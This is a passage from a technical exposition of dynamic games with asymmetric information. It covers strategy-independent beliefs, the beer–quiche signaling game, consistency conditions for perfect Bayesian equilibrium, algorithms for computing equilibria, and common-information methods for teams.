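If the first-stage rules are a¹ = αy¹ and a² = βy², the equilibrium equations become α = −(1 + β)/10 and β = −(1 + α)/6, so α = −5/59 and β = −9/59. The two response ratios are 1/5 and 1/3, and their product, 1/15, is well within the limit for uniqueness. Player 1's expected total cost is about 1.846 and player 2's is about 2.138. The paper gives 1.832 and 2.092, which omit the cost of the first actions.

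The game also has infinitely many other Nash equilibria. Suppose player 2 changes her second action to

b = −x̂/2 + λ(a¹ − g¹(y¹)),

where g¹(y¹) is what player 1 was supposed to do. Player 2 can compute the difference because she has learned both y¹ and a¹. For every number λ except −59/22, there is a Nash equilibrium with

g¹(y¹) = −(10λ + 5)y¹ / (22λ + 59),  g²(y²) = −(2λ + 9)y² / (22λ + 59).

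The case λ = 0 is the CIB-MPE. As λ grows, player 1's coefficient approaches −5/11 and player 2's approaches −1/11, so player 1 exerts most of the early control effort. Her expected cost rises to about 2.197, while player 2's falls to about 2.013.

Player 2 gains from this threat only because she never has to carry it out. If player 1 departed from her rule by an amount Δ, the extra term would add 2λ²Δ² to player 2's expected cost, and player 2 would do better to choose −x̂/2. Nash equilibrium allows such threats, but sequential rationality excludes them. The CIB-MPE is the only equilibrium of this game in which player 2 acts optimally after every first-stage outcome. In the binary game, by contrast, the extra equilibrium was still an equilibrium after every public history.

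Gupta and colleagues trace the extra equilibria to player 2's knowledge of a¹. They cite an earlier result by Tamer Başar, one of the paper's authors, that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if the players share their observations but not their actions. The players then behave just as they do in the CIB-MPE. Yet beliefs in that version depend on strategies, because the mean is now

m₂ = (y¹ + y²)/3 + g¹(y¹) + g²(y²).

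So a game can have a unique equilibrium that is easy to compute even when the players' beliefs are strategy-dependent. In this example, sharing the actions makes beliefs strategy-independent but also makes the threats possible.

### Other sources of independence

Past strategies can affect the common-information belief in two ways. A hidden action may have changed the state, or a public action may be evidence about something hidden. Nayyar and colleagues list several information structures that prevent both.

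| Game | What stays private | Why past strategies don't affect the belief |
|---|---|---|
| One-step delayed sharing | Each player's latest observation | Before the next move, players learn all the information behind the last actions |
| One-way delay | Player 2's latest observation | The same, except that player 1's observations are public at once |
| State that no action affects | Observations, for any length of delay | Actions don't change the state and never become public |
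| Global and local states | Each player's current local state | The global state and actions are public, and new local states don't depend on old ones |
| State controlled by player 1 | Player 2's last d observations, and possibly player 1's latest | By the next period, everything player 1 acted on is public, while player 2's actions don't affect the state and stay hidden |

The players' choices affect costs even if no action affects the state. Suppose two farmers in a shared valley take private soil readings and decide what to plant. If planting doesn't change the soil and neither farmer sees what the other planted, their planting rules don't affect what anyone should believe about the soil. This is true whether they exchange readings after one period or ten.

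Gupta and colleagues work through a linear version of the game with global and local states, where the expected value of a player's next local state is a linear function of the current global state and both players' current actions. An action may reveal a lot about the player's current local state, but that state no longer affects anything by the next period.

When only player 1 controls the state, player 2 may keep her observations private for many periods. Liu and Zhang mention network routing, where data reach different machines after different delays. Player 2's actions must also stay hidden, because if player 1 could see them, she might infer player 2's undisclosed observations.

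Two other games on the list need an extra condition for beliefs to be strategy-independent. In the first, the players see only a shared noisy reading of the global state. In the second, all past actions are public, but the players have lasting private information about a part of the state that no action affects. For example, the global state in the first game could be the fixed result of a coin toss, which player 1's local state may copy. In the second game, the result could be the part of the state that no action affects. In both games, player 1 may be the only one who knows the result, and how much her public actions reveal about it depends on her strategy, as in the High/Low game. Beliefs are strategy-independent in the first game if local states contain no extra information about the global state, and in the second if players disclose their private observations before the next move.

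### Private costs drawn afresh each period

Economists often assume that a firm's cost or a buyer's valuation is private and randomly redrawn every period. This is a simple case of the structure with local states. The public-good game introduced at the start, in which players maximize rewards, becomes an example if each player's cost is low with probability 1/2 in every period, independently of the past. The low cost here is L = 0.4.

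A high-cost player doesn't contribute. A low-cost player gets 0.6 by contributing. If she waits, she gets 1 with probability 1/2, the probability that the other player has a low cost and contributes. It is therefore an equilibrium for every low-cost player to contribute. Under this rule, a player who doesn't contribute reveals that her cost was high in that period, but the probability that her next cost is low is still 1/2, whereas it would be 0 if costs were permanent.

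Because the belief never changes, a belief-based strategy can't depend on past contributions. The players can play the one-period equilibrium in every period.

Belief-based strategies have more to respond to if the probabilities depend on public conditions, such as a firm's visible investments. Nayyar and colleagues compare their approach with a 2001 paper by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota on infinitely long games with private states. That paper gives a recursive method for finding equilibria when a player's belief about the others' states depends only on her own current state and not on her strategy.

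### Why a two-step delay brings strategies back

Under a two-step delay, what players observe and do in period 1 becomes public only at the start of period 3. Suppose the first state x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 1 sees it and chooses an action a₁ of 0 or 1. The next state is 1 with probability

(1 + x₁ + a₁)/4.

Player 2 observes nothing in period 1. The table gives the probability she should assign to x₂ = 1 under different disclosure rules.

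| Player 1's rule | Nothing disclosed | Only a₁ = 1 disclosed | a₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1 disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Copy the state | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Choose the opposite of the state | 1/2 | 1/2 | cannot occur |
| Always choose 0 | 3/8 | cannot occur | cannot occur |

When nothing is public, player 2's belief should be 5/8 if player 1 always chooses 1 and 3/8 if she always chooses 0, because her hidden action has already affected the new state.

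If only the action is disclosed, player 2's belief still depends on player 1's strategy. After a₁ = 1, player 2 has to infer what player 1 saw. If player 1 copies the state, x₁ must have been 1 and player 2's belief is 3/4. If she chooses the opposite, x₁ must have been 0 and the belief is 1/2. The strategy stops mattering only when both the action and the state are public, as under a one-step delay.

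Waiting doesn't help either. By period 3 the players know x₁ and a₁, but by then x₂ and a₂ are hidden.

### Learning the game from experience

All the methods so far assume that the analyst knows the state transition and observation probabilities. Liu and Zhang also consider players who maximize rewards and have to learn these probabilities by playing the game many times. They assume strategy-independent beliefs and informative observations. Observations are informative if there is a fixed κ > 0 such that, for any two beliefs about the state, the total difference between the observation probabilities they imply is at least κ times the total difference between the beliefs.

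The learning algorithm, like the approximate planning method, uses only the last L periods of the common record. When observations are informative, the effect of a wrong initial belief fades exponentially fast on average, so older data add little.

Dropping the older data makes beliefs depend on strategies again. A belief based on the last L periods also depends on how likely each state was when those periods began, which depends on the strategies used to collect the data. Liu and Zhang control the resulting error by first finding exploratory strategies that visit the reachable states often enough and then choosing actions at random over the last L periods.

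The algorithm estimates how likely each combination of types is given the shortened record, and how likely each new observation is given that record, the types and the actions. It can use these estimates to work out what any prescription would lead to, so it also avoids testing the many possible prescriptions one by one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium. Its running time and the number of samples it needs are both at most

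(AO)ᴱ · log(1/δ), with E = Cκ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(κε)).

A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, H is the number of periods and C is a constant. As in the planning result, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium only in zero-sum and common-reward games. The result covers games with one-step delays in one or both directions, games in which no action affects the state, and games in which one player controls the state.

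The exponent grows only logarithmically with the length of the game, but it grows quickly as observations become less informative. In the binary game κ is 1, because player 1 sees the state. If the players had only player 2's reading, which is wrong a third of the time, κ would be 1/3 and the factor κ⁻⁴ would rise from 1 to 81. The bound is quasi-polynomial, but it can still be far too large for practical use.

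Long delays also make games harder to solve, even where beliefs remain strategy-independent, because the number of types grows exponentially with the number of undisclosed observations. Liu and Zhang treat the delay as a constant, though their bounds keep the same order if the delay grows logarithmically with the horizon.

The PSPACE-hardness result doesn't show how much strategy independence helps, because some of the hard games have strategy-independent beliefs. For example, if all players share all their information and have a common reward, they face the single-controller problem, which is already PSPACE-complete in general.

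Liu and Zhang cite a stronger result from 2002 for teams whose members have different information, where beliefs can depend on strategies. Finding the best joint strategy for such a team can be NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. This result concerns the team's optimum, and finding an equilibrium can be easier.

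## A signaling game and the consistency conditions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In the games solved so far, an analyst could work out players' beliefs after any public history without knowing their strategies. This is impossible in the beer–quiche game, a small example from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987).

### Beer or quiche for breakfast

A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only she knows which. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees her choice and decides whether to fight her. Both players maximize expected payoffs. A strong sender prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The sender gets 1 for having her preferred breakfast and another 2 if the receiver doesn't fight her. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. Each entry in the table gives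 the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Sender's type | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The receiver is willing to fight only if he thinks the sender is weak with probability at least 1/2. He has no private information, so his belief about her type is the common-information belief π₂. Write γ(beer | x) for the probability that the sender's prescription assigns to beer when her type is x. By Bayes' rule,

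π₂(strong | beer) = 0.9 γ(beer | strong) / [0.9 γ(beer | strong) + 0.1 γ(beer | weak)].

| Sender's prescription | Probability of strong after beer | Probability of strong after quiche |
|---|---|---|
| Strong has beer, weak has quiche | 1 | 0 |
| Strong has quiche, weak has beer | 0 | 1 |
| Strong has beer, weak has each half the time | 18/19 | 0 |
| Both have beer | 0.9 | undefined |
| Both have quiche | undefined | 0.9 |

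Backward induction would start with the receiver, but his best response to beer depends on the sender's strategy. He should fight if only weak senders drink beer, but not if strong ones do too. The analyst therefore has to guess the sender's strategy, compute the beliefs that follow from it, find the receiver's best responses, and check that the sender would then stick to the guessed strategy.

Most guesses at an equilibrium fail. If strong senders have beer and weak ones have quiche, the receiver fights anyone who eats quiche. A weak sender then gets 1, but she could get 2 by drinking beer. If strong senders have quiche and weak ones have beer, a weak sender gets 0 but could get 3 by eating quiche. Both types can't randomize, because a strong sender is indifferent only if the probability of a fight is 1/2 higher after beer than after quiche, and a weak sender only if it is 1/2 lower. If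 just one type randomizes, one of the two types gains by switching to a single breakfast.

That leaves the two cases where both types have the same breakfast, which economists call pooling. If both have beer, the receiver learns nothing, still thinks the sender is strong with probability 0.9, and doesn't fight. A strong sender gets 3 and a weak one gets 2. The weak sender would get 3 from quiche if the receiver didn't fight, so he must fight with probability at least 1/2 after quiche to deter her. He is willing to fight only if he believes a sender who has quiche is weak with probability at least 1/2.

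If both types have quiche, a strong sender gets 2 and a weak one gets 3. Only the strong sender might switch, because beer without a fight would give her 3. To deter her, the receiver must fight with probability at least 1/2 after beer, so he has to believe that a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2.

Both equilibria depend on what the receiver believes after seeing a breakfast that no type chooses. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this belief, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Sequential rationality doesn't rule out either response, because fighting and not fighting are each optimal under some belief.

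### Removing the quiche equilibrium

The belief that supports pooling on quiche is odd. A weak sender gets 3 in that equilibrium and could get at most 2 by drinking beer, whereas a strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 by drinking beer. A sender who drinks beer is surely more likely to be strong.

Cho and Kreps turned this reasoning into a test called the intuitive criterion, which Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, divides into two steps. The analyst first finds the types that could gain from sending the unexpected message if the receiver chose their favourite among the responses that are optimal under some belief. She then assumes the receiver believes that only those types would send it. The equilibrium fails if one of them would now gain from every best response the receiver could make.

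In the quiche equilibrium, only a strong sender could gain by switching to beer. A receiver who believes that beer drinkers are strong doesn't fight, so the strong sender gets 3 instead of 2 by switching, and the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, only a weak sender could gain by switching to quiche. A receiver who believes that quiche eaters are weak fights them, so the weak sender would get 1 instead of 2 by switching, and the equilibrium passes.

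The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to this reasoning, as Cho and Kreps report, that if the receiver changes what he infers from one message, he should also change what he infers from the others. Zeng illustrates the problem with a job market where a high-type worker is worth 2 to a firm and a low-type worker is worth 1. A firm pays each worker what it expects him to be worth. An amount m of education costs a low type m and a high type m/2, and adds nothing to either's worth.

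Suppose only 1 percent of workers are low types. In the equilibrium where nobody gets education, everyone earns 1.99. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium. A low type who got education of 0.015 would net at most 1.985, so firms should conclude that a worker who gets that much is a high type, who then nets 1.9925. In the equilibrium that survives, high types get education of 1 and net 1.5, while low types net 1, so everyone is worse off than under pooling.

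Stiglitz argues that if education of 0.015 proves that a worker is a high type, then having no education proves that she is a low type, and firms should pay her only 1. Low types would then want the education too, so it would no longer prove a worker's type.

The quiche equilibrium fails even if we apply the objection to beer–quiche. If beer is a sign of strength, quiche becomes a sign of weakness, and a weak sender who keeps eating it has to fight and gets 1. She would get 2 by drinking beer, so both types drink beer, which is the equilibrium the intuitive criterion selects. Zeng proposes comparing whole equilibria in roughly this way, by checking whether the types that prefer one equilibrium would switch to it and whether the others would then follow. His test selects beer in this game, but in the job market it selects pooling when low types are rare.

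### What perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires

These refinements narrow the set of perfect Bayesian equilibria (PBE). A PBE is a pair (g, μ) of a strategy profile g and a belief system μ. The belief system gives each player, after every history she could observe, a probability distribution over what she hasn't observed.

The pair has to satisfy two requirements. Under sequential rationality, for each player i and every history hₜⁱ, player i's strategy from period t on maximizes

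E[ uₜⁱ + uₜ₊₁ⁱ + … + u_Tⁱ | hₜⁱ ],

where uₜⁱ is her payoff in period t and the expectation uses her belief μ(hₜⁱ) and the other players' strategies. Under consistency, the beliefs have to follow from the strategies. Economists agree on what this means for histories that the strategies could produce, where Bayes' rule applies. They disagree about off-path histories, and the name PBE covers several different concepts as a result.

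The differences don't matter in beer–quiche because, as Zeng notes, every PBE in signaling games of this kind is also a sequential equilibrium, the most demanding of the standard concepts. The differences start to matter when a player can use an unexpected action to draw conclusions about something other than the type of the player who took it.

### Bayes' rule on the path only

Weak PBE requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only at histories that have positive probability under the equilibrium strategies. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows how much this permits. In the example, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither of two players sees it. Player 1 chooses an experiment, and player 2 sees both the choice and the result. Player 2 then takes action 0, which gives her 0, or action 1, which gives her 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, so she is willing to take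 action 1 only if she thinks state 1 has probability at least 2/3. Player 1 wants her to take action 1 whatever the state.

Player 1's best experiment always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the probability of state 1 is exactly 2/3, so player 2 is willing to take action 1. This report occurs with probability 3/4. An experiment that reveals the state would lead to action 1 only half the time.

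Yet there is a weak PBE in which player 1 chooses the experiment that reveals the state. If she chose the better one instead and it reported 1, player 2 would be certain that the state was 0 and take action 0. Player 1 has no information about the state, so her choice of experiment can't be evidence about it. Weak PBE allows the belief anyway, because player 2 holds it only after an unexpected choice.

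### No signaling what you don't know

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, ruled out such inferences for a class of finite games in which all actions are public and the players' types are independent. They required three things:

- The belief about a player's type depends only on the earlier public history and that player's own latest action.
- Players use Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after a surprise.
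- Beliefs about different players' types remain independent.

In the public-good game with permanent private costs and a third player added, player 2 might contribute when everyone expects her never to. The others may then form almost any belief about her cost, but from then on they have to update that belief by Bayes' rule. Her contribution can't change what player 1 believes about player 3's cost, since player 2 doesn't know it. Economists call this restriction "no signaling what you don't know".

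*Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) uses the restriction in a model where bidders send private messages to a seller before she decides whether to hold an auction. The seller's belief about each bidder's valuation depends only on that bidder's own message, even if another bidder sends an unexpected message.

### Updating each part separately

Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions for independent types don't cover the game with experiments, because its actions are not all public. Watson's plain consistency, which he developed in a 2017 paper and has since revised, applies to games in general. Suppose a player regards two parts of the strategy profile, L and M, as independent, and then learns that L lies in a set E and M lies in a set D. If she had given D probability zero, Bayes' rule doesn't work for the two parts together. It still works for L, provided she had given E positive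 probability, and plain consistency then requires her to use it:

p′(L ∈ X) = p(L ∈ X and L ∈ E) / p(L ∈ E) for every set X.

In the game with experiments, Watson treats chance as another player with its own strategy. Player 1's choice may surprise player 2, but the experiment's result still has positive probability given that choice. Player 2 must therefore assign probability 2/3 to state 1 after a report of 1. Watson proves that, as a result, player 1 chooses the better experiment in every equilibrium that satisfies plain consistency.

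Even a moderate version of the condition implies subgame perfection, whereas weak PBE does not. It also allows some things that other definitions exclude, such as two players drawing different conclusions from the same surprising fact.

### Beliefs as limits

The consistency condition in Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) instead starts from strategies under which every player takes every available action with positive probability, so that Bayes' rule gives a belief after every history. The probabilities of unintended actions, called trembles, then shrink to zero. A belief system is consistent with the equilibrium strategies if it is the limit of the beliefs along some such sequence. Trembles at different decision points must be independent.

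In the quiche equilibrium, suppose a strong sender drinks beer by mistake with probability sε, and a weak one with probability wε. After beer, the probability that the sender is weak is

0.1wε / (0.1wε + 0.9sε) = w / (w + 9s).

The ε cancels, so this is also the limit. The analyst can get any belief by choosing s and w, which is why sequential equilibrium eliminates neither pooling equilibrium. But for the belief to reach 1/2, w must be at least 9s. A weak sender would have to choose beer by mistake at least nine times as often as a strong one, even though only the weak sender dislikes beer. The beer equilibrium requires weak senders to choose quiche by mistake at least nine times as often as strong ones, which is easier to accept because weak senders like quiche.

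### A belief that passes one test and fails another

In *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) give an example in which the outcome depends on whether trembles are independent. Firms A, B and C each choose whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of firms investing minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns 0. A and B choose simultaneously, and C chooses after seeing B's choice but not A's.

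If all three firms invest, each earns 3/2. If B stays out, C earns 1/2 by investing if A has invested and loses 1/2 if A has not. An assessment is a strategy profile together with a belief system. Consider one in which all three firms invest on the path of play, but if B unexpectedly stays out, C concludes that A did too and does not invest. Each firm's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and Bayes' rule holds on the path, so the assessment is a weak PBE.

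It isn't a sequential equilibrium. If A and B each stay out by mistake with probability ε, independently, then

P(A invested | B stayed out) = (1 − ε)ε / [(1 − ε)ε + ε²] = 1 − ε,

which tends to 1. C must go on believing that A invested, so it should invest.

Merotto and Wolitzky think C's inference may be reasonable, because C may suspect a shock that affected both firms. If such a shock keeps both out with probability ε, and B alone stays out with probability ε², then the probability that A invested, given that B stayed out, is ε²/(ε + ε²), which tends to 0 as ε does. They propose a version of PBE that allows correlated mistakes like these. It requires only that all the players' beliefs, on and off the equilibrium path, fit into one system of conditional probabilities.

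| Consistency condition | What it requires after a surprise | May C conclude that A stayed out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | Nothing | Yes |
| Merotto and Wolitzky's condition | Beliefs fit into a common system of conditional probabilities | Yes |
| No signaling what you don't know | The same, and a deviation isn't evidence of something that neither the deviator nor the observer knows | No |
| Plain consistency | Players update independent parts of the strategy profile separately | No |
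| Sequential equilibrium | Beliefs are limits under independent trembles | No |

The conditions become stronger down the table, except for plain consistency, which Merotto and Wolitzky show is neither stronger nor weaker than their own condition.

Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and therefore also an equilibrium of each weaker kind. But Watson points out that finding a suitable sequence of trembles can take a lot of work, and that the concept's definition doesn't extend to games with infinitely many actions, which are common in applied work. The choice of equilibrium concept also affects how far an analyst can simplify strategies. Tang and colleagues show that some summaries of the history preserve all sequential equilibrium payoffs but can lose payoffs under weak PBE or Watson's version.

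Pierpaolo Battigalli's strategic independence is a condition that falls between "no signaling what you don't know" and sequential equilibrium. It is different from "strategy-independent beliefs", despite the similar name. Strategic independence limits how a player may explain other players' deviations. Suppose A and B are both supposed to stay out, but B can invest a little or a lot. C sees what A did and whether B invested, but not how much. Under strategic independence, C's belief about the size of B's investment can't depend on what A did, because B chose without seeing A's action. "No signaling what you don't know" allows that belief to depend on A's action, because C knows what A did.

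A belief can satisfy strategic independence and still depend on strategies. In the original investment game, under independent trembles, C is certain that A invested if A's strategy is to invest, and that A stayed out if A's strategy is to stay out. A strategy-independent belief would be the same in both cases.

### Beliefs that infer nothing from actions

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, adapt PBE to games with a changing state. In their model, players maximize total expected reward. Each player privately observes a local state, her type, and everyone sees all past actions and possibly noisy signals of the local states. The local states start independent, and each evolves according to its previous value, the players' actions and random noise.

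They define a signaling-free belief, which treats past actions as fixed inputs. Actions still count as causes, since they may have changed the state, but nobody asks why a player chose them. For one player's local state x, after actions a and a public signal y, the belief changes according to

π̂ₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) P(y | x, a) π̂ₜ(x) / Σₓ P(y | x, a) π̂ₜ(x).

The ordinary update Fₜ uses πₜ in place of π̂ₜ and multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator by γ(aⁱ | x), the probability that the player's prescription assigns to her action when her state is x. If that probability is the same for every x, it cancels. In the beer–quiche game, the signaling-free probability that the sender is strong is 0.9 whether the sender chooses beer or quiche.

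Ouyang and colleagues use the signaling-free belief to determine which states are possible. Suppose a firm's machine is working or broken, a broken machine stays broken until someone publicly repairs it, and an inspection has shown that it is broken. If no one has repaired it since, the signaling-free belief assigns zero probability to a working machine, because no strategy could have led to one. A surprising price cut by the firm therefore shouldn't convince a rival that the machine works. Their consistency condition requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. After an action with probability zero, it allows any belief that assigns zero probability to the states the signaling-free belief rules out. They use the same condition to define common-information-based PBE (CIB-PBE).

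If beliefs are strategy-independent, the signaling-free belief is the only consistent one. Any public history that the rules allow can arise from a strategy profile in which the players take the recorded actions regardless of their types. Under that profile, the actions carry no information about types, so the resulting belief is the signaling-free belief. By strategy independence, every other profile that gives the history positive probability leads to the same belief.

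Trembles extend the argument to off-path histories. If players take every action with positive probability, every possible history has positive probability, so the belief at each one is the signaling-free belief however small the trembles are, and so is the limit of these beliefs as the trembles go to zero.

In the binary game with one-step delayed sharing, the new state is 1 with probability 3/5 after unequal actions. Without trembles, player 1's action may be unexpected, and the condition of Ouyang and colleagues, read literally, would then let player 2 become certain that the new state is 1, because state 1 is possible. To exclude this belief, strategy independence must also hold after unexpected histories, as it does by assumption in the linear-Gaussian games.

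Once the belief is settled, only sequential rationality remains to be shown, and it follows from backward induction. A CIB-MPE together with the signaling-free belief is therefore a PBE.

With strategy-dependent beliefs, an analyst could use the signaling-free belief wherever Bayes' rule gives no answer, and Ouyang and colleagues note that this always satisfies their consistency condition. But in beer–quiche it would leave no equilibrium. The receiver would still think the sender was strong with probability 0.9 after an unexpected breakfast, so he wouldn't fight. Weak senders would then deviate from the beer equilibrium by choosing quiche, and strong senders would deviate from the quiche equilibrium by choosing beer.

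### When signaling arises

Whether players signal depends on who has a use for the information. Ouyang and colleagues call a variable payoff relevant to a player if her expected future payoff depends on it when all other variables are held fixed. They distinguish four cases for a player's private information in period t.

| Relevant to the player herself | Relevant to others from t + 1 on | Does she signal? | Example |
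|---|---|---|---|
| In period t and later | No | Yes, when her action depends on it | Public good with permanent private costs |
| Not in period t | Yes | Only if revealing it benefits her | Costless messages |
| In period t | Yes | Possibly | Beer–quiche |
| Not from t + 1 on | No | No | Public good with costs redrawn each period |

With permanent private costs, player 1's cost never enters player 2's payoff. Player 2 still wants to know it, because it helps her predict whether player 1 will contribute.

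In some signaling games, the sender's message does not directly affect her payoff, so it matters to her only through the receiver's response. Some of these games have an equilibrium in which she reveals her information because the receiver's response benefits her. There may also be an equilibrium in which her messages convey no information and the receiver ignores them.

In the beer–quiche game, the sender's type matters to both players. Ouyang and colleagues count pooling as an absence of signaling, since the action reveals nothing about the type. But the receiver's belief is still strategy-dependent. He learns nothing from beer because both types drink it, and he would learn something if the two types chose different breakfasts. The absence of signaling in equilibrium therefore doesn't imply that beliefs are strategy-independent.

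An action may reveal information that no longer matters to anyone after period t. Nobody can use this information to predict payoffs or behaviour, but players can still use it to coordinate, as they could with the old state in the binary game. Ouyang and colleagues don't call this signaling, because the information serves only as a coordination device.

### Checking and computing equilibria

Merotto and Wolitzky make their version of PBE easier to check by assigning a rank and a positive weight to each point in the game. Points that players expect to reach have rank 0, and more surprising ones have higher ranks. After a surprise, a player considers only the lowest-ranked points that fit what she has seen, and their weights determine their relative probabilities. In the investment game, C concludes that A stayed out if the point where both A and B stayed out has rank 1 and the point where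 only B stayed out has rank 2.

They prove that beliefs fit into a common system of conditional probabilities exactly when some set of ranks and weights produces them and satisfies a few conditions along each path. Ranks and weights require far fewer numbers, even in a small game. A full system for the eight possible outcomes of the investment game contains 65,280 conditional probabilities, while the ranking needs only one rank and one weight for each of 15 points.

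*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding PBE in two-player games, which don't need any special structure. The paper uses Giacomo Bonanno's definition of PBE, which orders all points in the game by plausibility. An action that a player uses in equilibrium leaves plausibility unchanged, and any other action lowers it. Players give positive probability only to the most plausible points that fit what they know, and use Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. C's suspicion about A would also satisfy this definition, since the point where both firms stayed out can be more plausible than the point where only B stayed out.

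The algorithm adapts counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method in which a computer plays a game against itself many times. At each decision point, the computer adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, which is the action's regret, and uses actions with more regret more often. The method outputs the average strategy over all rounds. The standard method gives less weight to decision points that the other player's strategy rarely reaches, and none to those it never reaches, so play there can remain poor.

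Konicki and colleagues remove that weighting and evaluate each action as if the player had already reached the decision point, using her beliefs about how she got there. After each round, the algorithm recomputes the beliefs using Bayes' rule on the path. Off the path, where the definition leaves a choice, it gives equal probability to the most plausible points. In beer–quiche, equal probabilities would make the receiver indifferent about fighting, which is just enough to support either pooling equilibrium.

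For two-player zero-sum games, they prove that the algorithm converges to a PBE. After T rounds, the most a player could gain by changing her action at any decision point is at most

Δ|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs and |A| is the number of actions available there. The running time is at most proportional to the number of rounds, the number of points in the game tree and the square of the largest number of actions.

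Other games have no such guarantee, so Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from two versions of a card game, with payoffs on the order of 10. After 500 rounds, the largest gain available at any decision point averaged 0.0104 in the smaller version and 0.0113 in the larger one. After 5,000 rounds, the averages were 0.0073 and 0.0096. These are close approximations, but running ten times as many rounds reduced the error by only 30 percent in the smaller version and 15 percent in the larger one. The zero-sum bound would fall by 68 percent. The results don't show that the error would eventually disappear. The algorithm usually took longer than the standard method, but within the same order of magnitude.

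They also used the algorithm to build simplified models of games too large to write out in full. Their procedure repeatedly solves the current model, finds good responses to the solution, and adds them to the model. For a related card game, computing a PBE at each step mostly produced better models than computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium. For a bargaining game, neither was clearly better, possibly because players in the simplified models often knew exactly where they were in the game, so beliefs mattered less.

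## Why strategy-dependent beliefs are harmless in teams but not among rivals

In the beer–quiche game, an analyst has to guess the sender's strategy before she can work out the receiver's beliefs. Beliefs can depend on strategies in the same way in a team, where all players share one payoff. The analyst can still solve a team's problem backward, but she generally can't do this for rivals.

### Guessing a partner's bit

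Player 1 sees a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and chooses action 0 or 1. Player 2 sees the action but not the bit, and guesses the bit. Both players get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and both maximize its expected value. The action doesn't directly affect the reward or change the bit, so its only use is as a signal.

| Player 1's prescription | Probability that the bit is 1 after action 0 | Probability that the bit is 1 after action 1 | Chance of a right guess |
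|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 1/2 | undefined | 1/2 |
| Copy the bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always choose 1 | undefined | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If player 2 thinks the bit is 1 with probability π, her best guess is right with probability

V₂(π) = max(π, 1 − π).

This solves the second period for every belief. In the first period, the team chooses player 1's prescription, and player 2 will know the choice. The next belief is therefore F₁(π₁, γ¹, a), where γ¹ is the prescription player 1 actually uses. Averaging V₂ over the possible actions gives the last column of the table, so the team should either copy or reverse.

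A team can choose either copying or reversing the bit, as long as both players choose the same one. If player 1 copies the bit and player 2 thinks she reverses it, every guess is wrong. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, point out that team members can agree on this in advance. In a game, each player's strategy is her own private information, and the others can only predict it.

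### A coordinator for the team

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) developed the common-information approach, a general method for teams, in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the common information. In each period, she gives each team member a prescription to apply to their private information. She resembles the virtual players used earlier for games, except that she chooses for everyone and so knows every prescription in use.

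The coordinator is a single controller who can't see the state. What is hidden from her is the system's state and all the private information, and what she observes is each new piece of common information. She can treat her belief as the state and solve

Vₜ(π) = max E[ r(Xₜ, γ¹(Pₜ¹), γ²(Pₜ²)) + Vₜ₊₁(Fₜ(π, γ¹, γ², Zₜ₊₁)) | πₜ = π ],

where r is the team's reward and the maximum is over both prescriptions. (The paper minimizes costs.) The solution is a global optimum, so no other strategies do better, including those that use the whole public history. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because each member can solve the same equations and work out every prescription from the common information.

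The method can also save work. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis give a one-period example in which two controllers share one binary observation, and each also has a private binary observation and chooses between two actions. The controllers have 256 possible pairs of strategies. A coordinator can consider each value of the shared observation separately, so she only has to compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of the two values.

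A Nash equilibrium is not always a global optimum. In the bit game, the players are in equilibrium if player 1 always chooses 0 and player 2 always guesses 0. Neither can improve the result alone, but the guess is right only half the time. An analyst who improved one player's strategy at a time could get stuck there, while the coordinator can change both strategies together.

Choosing strategies together also makes the belief sufficient. If one member's strategy used the whole public history, her partner might need that history to predict her. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis prove that the team loses nothing if all its members switch to belief-based strategies at the same time.

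### A secret change of rule

Now suppose player 1 gets 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Each player maximizes her own expected payoff.

Player 2 assumes that player 1 copies the bit, so she guesses 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. But player 1 secretly reverses the bit, choosing 1 when it is 0 and 0 when it is 1, so player 2 is always certain of the wrong value. She can't detect the change from the actions, because each still occurs half the time, as she expected.

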